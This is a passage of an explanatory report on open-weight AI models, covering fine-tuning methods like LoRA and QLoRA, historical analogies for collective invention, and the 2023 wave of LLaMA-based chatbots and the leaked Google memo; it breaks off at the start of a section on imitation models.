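# Open-source iteration in AI: does it speed up progress, and how quickly does it spread dangerous capabilities?

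## What does releasing a model's weights allow other developers to do?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models this way, and in August 2025 OpenAI did so for the first time since 2019. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users send it requests over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's are closed. When weights are public, developers who have never met can modify the model, publish the result, and build on each other's versions. This process, called open iteration, began growing quickly in 2023. People disagree about whether it speeds up AI progress, and about how quickly it makes dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, available to anyone. Both disputes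 depend on what developers can do with downloaded weights and how much it costs.

### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two small processing units in a neural network, and together the weights determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training software sets the weights. It gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

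Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from web pages, books and computer code. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue a passage, but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, covers all later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

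Pre-training has usually been the expensive part of developing a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually exact figures for a cheaper model. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, or $5.328 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, while post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000. That ratio of more than 500 to one probably overstates the difference, because the figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and some of the post-training drew on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, which also cost money to train.

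*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. Pre-training took about 47 days and post-training about 9 on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a total cost of $2.75 million. The team had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings. After the first release, they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost roughly $226,000 at the same hourly price.

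The difference has been shrinking as developers put more into the later stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the product page for Cursor's *Composer*, Cursor's additional training accounted for 85% of the computing that went into the finished model. A developer who starts from public weights can therefore spend a little or a lot on further training, without paying for the run that produced the base model.

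Developers can also build several models from the same base. DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, from a single base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Cursor used one Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for two successive products (*Introducing Composer 2.5*).

### Open weights and open source

Many people call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term loosely, for models whose architecture and weights are freely available, without precise conditions on the licence. In ordinary software, the term means that the source code is public and the licence places few limits on what users do with it. Most public models don't meet that standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for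 training it. Releasing a model this way is somewhat like releasing a compiled program without its source code, although weights are much easier to modify than compiled code.

| What the developer makes available | What others can do |
|---|---|
| Access through a service | Send requests and collect the outputs; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers |
| Weights of the finished model | Run it privately, fine-tune it, compress it, remove its safeguards |
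| Weights of the base model too | Redo the post-training from the developer's own starting point |
| Weights, data, training code and intermediate checkpoints | Repeat or change any stage of training; trace behaviour back to the data |

Open-weight releases differ in how much they include. Alibaba released its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model without the base model it was trained from, while Olmo 3's training data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage are all public. One use for the extra material is checking research results. Several teams had studied reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose training data was secret, so they could not rule out that the data contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which such leakage made spurious rewards raise scores as much as genuine ones. When the data is public, a researcher can search it for the test questions.

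Developers can usually adapt a model to a particular task with only its weights. The training data and method are more useful for learning how to build the next model. Companies withhold these more often than weights, though technical reports like DeepSeek's describe much of the method.

Licences affect businesses more than anyone else. After reports that Cursor's Composer 2 used Kimi K2.5, Moonshot stated that Cursor had access through a hosting company "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A company with customers has to settle licensing questions like this, but a licence is a much weaker constraint on someone who already intends to break the law.

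### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the training software also has to keep running figures for each one. Fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, this way took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), and each fine-tuned version was a new 350-gigabyte file.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For one such matrix $W$, the adapted version is

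$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer picks $r$, called the rank, and keeps it small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is also zero and the model begins exactly as it was released.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, or 256 times fewer. For any square matrix with $d$ rows, using rank $r$ reduces the number of trained entries by a factor of $d/(2r)$, so doubling the rank halves that factor.

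The developer gives up some freedom in the correction, because a rank-8 update can alter that matrix's output in at most 8 independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task rarely needs more, and in their tests LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better, sometimes with a rank of only one or two. The tasks were fairly narrow, though: classifying sentences, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. The researchers expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters. Cursor updated all the weights when it used reinforcement learning to make a general coding agent, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

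For the jobs it suits, LoRA greatly reduces the memory and storage developers need. It cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4, and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the file for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions plus the shared original would take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Later developers often correct more of the model. *BaLoRA* (2026), for example, describes LoRA as using a pair of small matrices in every linear layer. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

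Adapter files are so small that people share them in bulk. *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of adapters at hundreds of thousands, including those for image generators. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), researchers used a rank-8 adapter to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write doctors' notes, training less than 1% of the weights.

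### Quantization and distillation

LoRA makes a model easier to change, and quantization makes it easier to run by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly store weights in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 gigabytes for its weights, more than most consumer graphics cards can hold. At 4 bits, or half a byte, it needs 6.5 gigabytes, which many ordinary cards and laptops have. In practice the total is somewhat higher, since the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software groups the weights, stores a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 levels. Rounding reduces accuracy, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls.

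Quantization does not make every open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Kimi K2.5 would still need about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits. Anyone may download a model of that size, but running it takes a server, which most people would have to rent.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. DeepSeek trained V3 this way, on worked reasoning from a model in its R1 series, and some researchers have obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works on closed models if the student's developer can collect enough of their answers. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation cannot directly surpass the best existing models, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability. It can still help a developer combine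 abilities. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields from one base model, then used their outputs to train a single general model. The general model was only slightly weaker than each specialist in its own field, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

### Release cannot be undone

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. It can delete its own copy, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove theirs, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them or upload them elsewhere. The same is true of weights that leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

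Releasing the weights also makes flaws harder to fix. When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw on its servers, every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make people switch, and as Seger and colleagues observe, anyone exploiting the flaw has a reason not to. Safeguards are also weaker. Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but others who have the weights can use more post-training to remove the refusals. A closed provider can also add filters around the model, watch for abuse and suspend accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies running on private machines.

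A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep patient records on its own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter the copy the hospital has tested. But this also means the developer has to assess nearly all the risks before release, including those from modifications that nobody has tried yet.

### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say that open release speeds up AI progress may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

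People who say that open iteration speeds up progress may mean that it advances the frontier sooner, where the frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. That requires open iteration to help someone build a model better than every existing one, earlier than would otherwise have happened. Composer 2 shows how this could happen. Cursor started with Moonshot's weights, adopted a published correction to a common reinforcement learning method, and reached scores close to those of leading closed models on coding tests. However, even the later Composer 2.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, scoring 69.3% against 82.7% in Cursor's own comparison.

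A different claim is that open-weight models are taking less time to match closed ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. R1 was the first open-weight model of that standard, but it did not advance the frontier, because o1 was already on the market.

Or they may mean that a given capability becomes cheaper and more widely held. Cursor priced Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $2.50 per million output tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents, at between a sixtieth and a tenth of the cost of the higher-effort closed models above it. Cursor has not released Composer 2.5's weights, so in this case an open model led to a cheaper closed one. Quantized models that run on laptops make a capability more widely held, because more people can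 have their own copy.

These effects can easily occur separately. If a published method helps open and closed developers equally, the frontier advances and the lag between them stays the same. The lag can also shrink without any help from open iteration, if closed developers slow down. For misuse, the frontier may matter less than price and availability, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and can run an open-weight one where its developer can't monitor it.

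## How could many developers sharing one base model speed up progress?

Once a developer releases a base model's weights, thousands of others can try to improve it at the same time. How much this speeds up progress depends on how well their efforts combine. Economists have studied similar arrangements among ironmasters, steam engineers, programmers and geneticists.

### Cheap entry, parallel attempts and shared materials

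A university group that could never afford a training run like DeepSeek-V3's can train a LoRA adapter on a rented GPU and learn within hours or days whether an idea works. Seger and colleagues add that people gain skills by working with strong open models, which over time gives companies, universities and regulators more people to hire.

Low cost matters because nobody can reliably predict which changes will help, so developers mostly have to try different training examples or reward settings and see what works. When hundreds of people try different things in the same month, one of them may find something that a single team would have needed years to reach. If they all follow the same recipe, they will learn little more than one of them would alone. Seger and colleagues think open developers may be especially valuable to frontier research if their strategies vary widely.

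Developers also save each other work by publishing data and code, which tend to stay useful longer than adapters. An adapter adjusts the matrices of one base model, so it is no use with a different one, but the examples used to train it will work with almost any model. When a better base model comes out, developers can fine-tune it on the same examples instead of collecting new ones.

Leaderboards help developers find the better versions of a model faster. If developers can score a new model on a public test in an hour, they soon know which of last week's versions to build on. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, use its leaderboard this way.

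Outside developers can fix a problem in the base model and send the fix to the company that released it, for use in the next version. Seger and colleagues also expect large laboratories to use open-source ideas in training runs that the people who had those ideas could never afford. Closed developers can use these ideas too, without publishing anything in return.

### Merging models

Seger and colleagues give Linux as the main precedent. Volunteers and companies developed the operating system together, and it came to compete with Windows and MacOS, which had far more funding. But a Linux maintainer can read a proposed change before accepting it, while nobody can tell what a change to a billion weights does by reading it. Developers can instead add such changes together and test the result, which they call model merging.

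Suppose one developer trains an adapter on medical text and another trains one on French, both from the same base. For each matrix $W$, a third developer can apply both corrections:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Developers can add together two adapters made for the same base model without further training. If each adapter has rank 8, their sum can have a rank of up to 16, so a series of small adapters can eventually make a large change. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, in which a Google researcher called fine-tunes "stackable" for this reason.

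Adding two corrections does not always add their benefits, though. In a simple model, each developer has found the best possible correction for one task, and error on that task grows with the square of the weights' distance from their best values. Applying the correction at a fraction $t$ of its full strength then gives $2t - t^2$ of the full gain. If the tasks depend on unrelated weights, adding both corrections gives both gains in full. Averaging the two finished models applies each correction at half strength, which keeps 75% of each gain. With ten unrelated corrections, averaging keeps only 19% of each gain.

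Now suppose both developers fixed the same fault with the same correction. Adding the two corrections moves the model twice as far as it should go, so it ends up as far from the best setting as it started and the gain is lost. Averaging them preserves the full gain. The right way to merge therefore depends on how much the corrections overlap, which developers usually have to find out by testing.

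A shared base also lets developers who have never met combine their models by averaging the weights. This works because models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep their abilities in the same places. Two networks trained separately may have similar abilities but store them in different places. The 12th unit in a layer of one might do roughly the job of the 700th in the other, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated parts.

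### An illustration of the search

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose each attempt to improve a model changes its ability by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. About two-thirds of attempts then change the model's ability by less than $s$ in either direction.

If 1,000 developers each make one independent attempt on the same base, the largest gain will average about 3.2$s$. Increasing the number of developers to 10,000 would raise that only slightly, to about 3.9$s$.

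If 100 developers instead work in ten rounds, and everyone starts each round from the previous round's best result, they still make 1,000 attempts in total. The best of 100 attempts gains about 2.5$s$, so ten rounds gain about 25$s$ if the gains add.

Part of that gain comes from having ten rounds. If the same 100 developers worked in isolation, each keeping their own successes and discarding their failures, the average developer would gain about 4$s$ over ten rounds and the luckiest about 9$s$. Sharing takes the group more than two and a half times as far as the luckiest isolated developer and about six times as far as the average one, which is much less than 100 times as far, even though there are 100 developers. A lone developer with time for 1,000 rounds would gain about 400$s$, so under these assumptions working in parallel saves time rather than effort.

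In practice, gains probably shrink from round to round, because developers find the easy improvements first. If the spread of outcomes falls by a fifth each round, ten rounds gain about 11$s$, and an unlimited number would gain about 12.5$s$. Working in rounds still beats a single round of 1,000 unless the spread falls by more than about 77% each time.

Developers also have to pick winners by test scores, which partly reflect luck. If $e$ is the standard deviation of the random error in a score, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is, on average,

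$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

When the error is as large as the real variation, half the winner's apparent gain is noise. The winner of a round of 100 appears to gain 3.5$s$ but really gains about 1.8$s$, so ten rounds yield 18$s$ instead of the 25$s$ they would yield without error. The share of noise grows as real improvements get smaller, reaching four-fifths when $s$ is half of $e$.

Errors this large are easy to get. On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model with a 70% chance of answering each one correctly has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If 1,000 developers entered models of this ability, and luck affected each entry independently, the top one would score about 76.5%. Retesting the leading entries on new questions would reveal most of this error, but a leaderboard that uses the same questions for months gives developers many chances to pick models that scored well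 by luck, or to tune their models to the test.

### What limits the gains

Duplicated work reduces the gain less than one might expect. If 100 attempts contain only 30 different ideas, the expected gain from the best one falls by about a fifth, from 2.5$s$ to 2.0$s$, even though 70 of the attempts were duplicates.

Many attempts help less if everyone makes the same assumptions. Suppose half the variance in outcomes comes from something all the attempts share, such as a popular dataset. The best of 100 will then beat the average attempt by only 1.8$s$, and if the dataset is bad, more attempts with it won't fix that. Leaderboards can encourage shared assumptions, since the obvious way to climb one is to copy the leader and change something small.

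The base model also limits how far developers can improve it. In the example with shrinking gains, developers who have reached 11$s$ can gain little more than another 1$s$, however many people join them. To go much further, they need a new base, and someone has to pay for it. The limit is hard to know beforehand, and people can easily underestimate it. DeepSeek, for example, got R1 by applying more reinforcement learning to a base it already had.

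A shortage of computing power also limits open developers, because it makes ideas hard to test at scale. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for one a hundred times larger, and finding out can require an expensive training run. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. They also noted that high-quality data is scarce and that skilled staff are concentrated at leading companies. They concluded that almost all advances at the frontier would come from those companies, and that open release would do more to help people find new uses for AI.

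Their argument partly depends on counting fine-tuning as progress in applying models, not in capability, on the grounds that a fine-tuned model builds on abilities another model already has. That is harder to defend now that a company like Cursor can put most of a model's total computing into the stages after it downloads the base model. But the same trend supports their point about resources, because as post-training comes to matter more, it also costs more, and fewer independent developers can afford to do it at the level that would advance the frontier.

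### Iron furnaces and steam engines

Rival firms shared technical improvements long before software existed. Allen (1983) named the practice in *Collective invention*, a study of iron producers in Cleveland, in northern England, from 1850 to 1875. According to Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, these firms spent little on research but freely told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces performed. Over those 25 years, the industry cut its fuel use and costs by building taller furnaces and using hotter air, in many small steps. Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, documents another case in American steel-making between 1866 and 1885.

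The Cleveland firms had the same reason to share that AI developers have. The innovation researcher Sonali Shah, in a passage on the P2P Foundation's *User Firms in the 18th Century Iron Industry* (the title has the wrong century), explains that engineers did not understand the science of blast furnaces well enough to predict what a new design would do, so they had to build it to find out. But each Cleveland firm tested its idea on a full-size working furnace, while a developer who tries an idea on a small language model still doesn't know whether it will work on a large one.

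Allen's case also has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how quickly the furnaces would have improved if the firms had kept their designs secret. The mines of Cornwall offer a rough comparison, because engineers there worked under a restrictive patent before they began to share. They rated pumping engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water they could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. In Nuvolari's account, the best engines before James Watt's had a duty of 7 to 10 million. Watt's separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, raised this to 18 million, and later versions of his engine reached 26 million.

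Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the money they saved on fuel, and refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to improve it. Those they blocked included Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a compound steam engine in 1781. The patent ran until 1800. In the early nineteenth century Cornish engineers began to share their designs, and a long series of improvements followed. This timing is consistent with the patent having held them back, though other things changed in those decades too. The Cornish engineers also started from an engine that Watt had already made far more efficient. In AI, the company that trains a new base model is somewhat like Watt, and the developers who fine-tune it are more like the later Cornish engineers.

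### A randomised contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested code sharing directly in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest site, and gave them two weeks to write a program that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. They split the participants at random into three groups of equal skill. In one group, everyone could see each submission's code and score immediately. In another, participants could see each other's scores but not code. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared it in the second.

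Each group competed for the same total prize money. Where sharing was immediate, half the money went to people whose code the top five finishers credited.

| | No sharing during the contest | Sharing in the second week | Immediate sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
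| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group with immediate sharing made less than a third as many attempts as the group without sharing and still produced the best program. This fits the search illustration, in which people who start from the latest winner need fewer attempts. Of the 33 people who submitted, 30 looked at others' code, opening 34 programs each on average. Most of the benefit went to the top of the field, and the median was slightly lower than without sharing.

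Participants also worked less when others could see their code. Those who submitted reported about 10 hours of work, compared with 14 in the group without sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this to weaker incentives, since competitors could immediately reuse a participant's work.

Boudreau and Lakhani also argue that sharing narrowed the search. The participants who shared tried fewer approaches in total, and their submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. But they also made far fewer submissions, so part of the narrowing probably came from doing less work. Per submission, they tried more approaches, 0.19 against 0.08. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, and they warn that the higher score under sharing may not generalise. On a harder problem, a group might settle early on an approach that works fairly well and never find a better one.

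The contest resembles open AI development in that people could copy a leading entry, change it and get a new score almost immediately. But it was easier in ways that favour sharing. The scoring was automatic and precise, so luck mattered much less than it does on many AI benchmarks. Any participant could also fully test an idea, which an open developer often can't do with a very large model.

### Cheaper access to laboratory mice

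A change in the rules for using genetically engineered mice gives better evidence of what happens when an expensive tool becomes cheap. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. To use these mice, academics had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The rules for mice made by other methods stayed the same.

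In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) counted citations to the papers that first described 2,171 engineered mice, 130 of which came under the agreements. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. After the agreements, annual citations to papers on the 130 mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

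Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, compared with 13% among those who had, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The number of new keywords in the citing papers rose by 26%, which suggests that researchers were using the mice to study new subjects.

The size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, reports that the immediate increase falls to about 15%, with further growth of about 5% a year, if the analysis allows the affected mice to have had their own trend all along.

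This closely parallels releasing a model's weights, because the mice already existed and only the cost of using them changed. It is good evidence that cheaper access brings in new people. It is much weaker evidence of faster progress at the frontier, since a 30% rise in citations could come from many modest papers and no major discovery.

The mouse researchers branched into new subjects, while the programmers who shared code tried fewer approaches. A likely reason is that the researchers chose their own questions, while the programmers competed for one score. If so, open weights should lead to more variety when developers adapt a model to their own needs and less variety when they compete on the same leaderboard.

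Sharing could also slow progress if it discouraged people from making the original tools. The published *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) found no fall in the creation of new mice. But academic scientists build careers on publications and citations, so they can benefit when others use their work. Most of the organisations that pre-train large models are companies that have to recover the cost. Releasing weights may help them by bringing free improvements from outside developers or sales of related services, but if those benefits stop covering the cost, the companies could stop supplying new base models.

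## What did the 2023 wave of fine-tuned LLaMA models achieve?

The first large test of open iteration on language models used leaked weights. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Someone leaked the weights on 3 March, according to the timeline in the Google memo that Patel and Ahmad published. By the end of May, university groups and hobbyists had built several chatbots from LLaMA, mostly for a few hundred dollars or less, and rated them close to ChatGPT. If those ratings were right, open developers had nearly caught up with OpenAI in three months.

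### Running LLaMA at home

LLaMA suited people with little hardware because Meta had trained small models on a lot of text. Meta pre-trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT, an earlier open model of similar size. Georgi Gerganov then wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs quantized LLaMA models on an ordinary processor without a GPU.

Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* describes early efforts to run LLaMA on small devices. On Saturday 11 March, Artem Andreenko reported running the smallest LLaMA, at 4 bits per weight, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. On Monday, Anish Thite had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later an older Pixel 5 took one second per token. The memo, from early May,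 mentions people running models on a Pixel 6 at five tokens per second. If those models were about the same size as Thite's, generation on that phone had become 130 times faster in under two months.

Developers made this improvement by rewriting the program that runs the weights, without training a model, and they could measure the result by timing the program. It was harder to tell whether the models themselves were getting better.

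### Chatbots for a few hundred dollars

The leaked LLaMA was a base model, so it often failed to follow instructions. To fix this, developers needed examples of instructions with good answers, which companies like OpenAI had paid people to write. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford instead generated 52,000 examples by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with 175 that people had written. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the generated examples for three hours on eight GPUs.

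Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the true win rate could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower. The test questions were also mostly everyday requests, such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often made things up, and that it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They soon took down the public demo because of its cost and its weak content filters. But they had already published the data and the training recipe, and Eric Wang quickly adapted the recipe to use LoRA, so that training finished within hours on a single gaming GPU.

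LMSYS, a group of researchers from four US universities and one in Abu Dhabi, released the next well-known model, Vicuna, on 30 March. According to *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They adapted Alpaca's training code to handle longer conversations. They also rented spare GPUs that the cloud company could take back at any time, which cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300. To evaluate the model, they had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and rate each chatbot's answers out of ten. They described this in a footnote as "a fun and non-scientific evaluation".

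Around the same time, the company Nomic released GPT4All, trained on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo for $100, according to the memo. GPT4All was also a collection of other people's models, which made them easier to find and try. At Berkeley, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) made *Koala* by fine-tuning LLaMA on dialogue gathered from the web. They asked people, rather than GPT-4, to compare the answers.

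OpenAssistant got its examples from volunteers instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others wrote competing replies, and still others ranked them. The organisers gave points for each task, ran leaderboards, and kept a "Trollboard" of users whose messages attracted complaints. Of the contributors surveyed, 89% were men and the median age was 26. A small number of people wrote much of the data. But anyone could use the dataset without breaking OpenAI's terms, which prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

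In late May a group at the University of Washington used this dataset to train Guanaco. Their main contribution was a way to fine-tune the largest LLaMA on one GPU. LoRA alone would not have been enough, because the frozen weights still fill 130 gigabytes at 16 bits. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the base model at 4 bits. The training software unpacks each matrix to 16 bits when a calculation uses it, and the adapters stay at 16 bits. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, so the researchers spaced the 16 possible 4-bit values to match, with more of them near zero. They also compressed the scale stored with each group of weights, which saved another 3 gigabytes.

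QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. On models small enough to fine-tune both ways, it matched ordinary fine-tuning when every layer had adapters, but not when only two kinds of matrix had them, as was common practice.

| Model | Date in 2023 | Training examples | Cost of fine-tuning | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
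| Alpaca 7B | 13 March | 52,000, written by text-davinci-003 | Under $100, plus under $500 for data | Won 90 comparisons with text-davinci-003, lost 89 |
| Vicuna 13B | 30 March | 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's score from GPT-4 |
| Koala 13B | 3 April | Dialogue from the web | About $100 | At least tied with ChatGPT in over half of comparisons |
| OpenAssistant | 15 April | Volunteers' conversations | Donated computing | 48.3% of preferences, against 51.7% for ChatGPT |
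| Guanaco 65B | May | 9,000 OpenAssistant examples | One GPU for 24 hours | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score from GPT-4 |

These costs cover only fine-tuning. Meta had used about 135,000 GPU hours to pre-train LLaMA-13B, which would cost $270,000 at $2 an hour, or 900 times what LMSYS spent. Several of the projects also depended on OpenAI's models for their training examples.

### The Google memo

Patel and Ahmad published the memo on 4 May in their newsletter SemiAnalysis. They had confirmed that it came from a Google researcher, but they disagreed with it. The researcher used "no moat" to mean that neither Google nor OpenAI had an advantage that competitors couldn't easily copy.

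The researcher argued that small models would overtake large ones because many people could keep improving them. A LoRA update for a popular size of model cost about $100 and took less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea could try it. Others could build on the result, and the improvements would accumulate. A company that trained a giant model from scratch would discard all such improvements each time, and would be too slow to keep up.

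The author therefore argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Secrecy would not help either, since researchers kept leaving for rivals and taking what they knew with them. The author wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and become the company whose technology open developers built on, as it had done with Chrome and Android. Meta had got into that position by accident, and was receiving "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

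Much of this depended on improvements accumulating in the weights, and the best-known models showed little sign of that. Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala, Guanaco and the LLaMA version of OpenAssistant all started from Meta's original weights, not from each other's. They shared data, code and tests instead. Vicuna used Alpaca's training code, and Guanaco used OpenAssistant's conversations and Vicuna's 80 test questions. This sharing saved a lot of work, but it differs from stacking one adapter on another, and a company training a giant model could use the same data and code.

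The memo's cost comparison was also uneven. It said open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, but the $100 paid for fine-tuning a model that someone else had pre-trained.

The memo's best-known evidence was a chart of model quality as judged by GPT-4, with ChatGPT set at 100%. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, reports the scores as 68% for LLaMA-13B, 76% for Alpaca-13B, 92% for Vicuna-13B and 93% for Google's own chatbot, Bard. The memo's author adapted the chart from LMSYS's announcement and added labels placing Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. The memo's timeline dates Vicuna to 19 March, but by LMSYS's date it came 17 days after Alpaca, so the pace was impressive but did not double.

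The percentages are less direct than they look. LMSYS compared each of the other chatbots with Vicuna, not with ChatGPT. Against LLaMA, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 694 points in total and LLaMA 513. Against ChatGPT, it gave Vicuna 638 and ChatGPT 693. Multiplying the two ratios reproduces LLaMA's place on the chart:

$$\frac{513}{694} \times \frac{638}{693} \approx 0.68$$

The same calculation gives 76% for Alpaca and 93% for Bard. It is reasonable only if Vicuna's answers got the same marks every time, but GPT-4 gave them a total of 638 next to ChatGPT and 704 next to Alpaca. That 10% difference, for answers to the same 80 questions, is larger than the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT on the chart. The 68% score for a base model with no training in following instructions is also odd, and suggests that GPT-4 was using only the upper part of the scale.

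### Style and knowledge

The most direct challenge to the claim of near parity came from a study that appeared the following month, whose team included everyone who had built Koala. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, varying the size of the base model and the amount of imitation data separately. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and the data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

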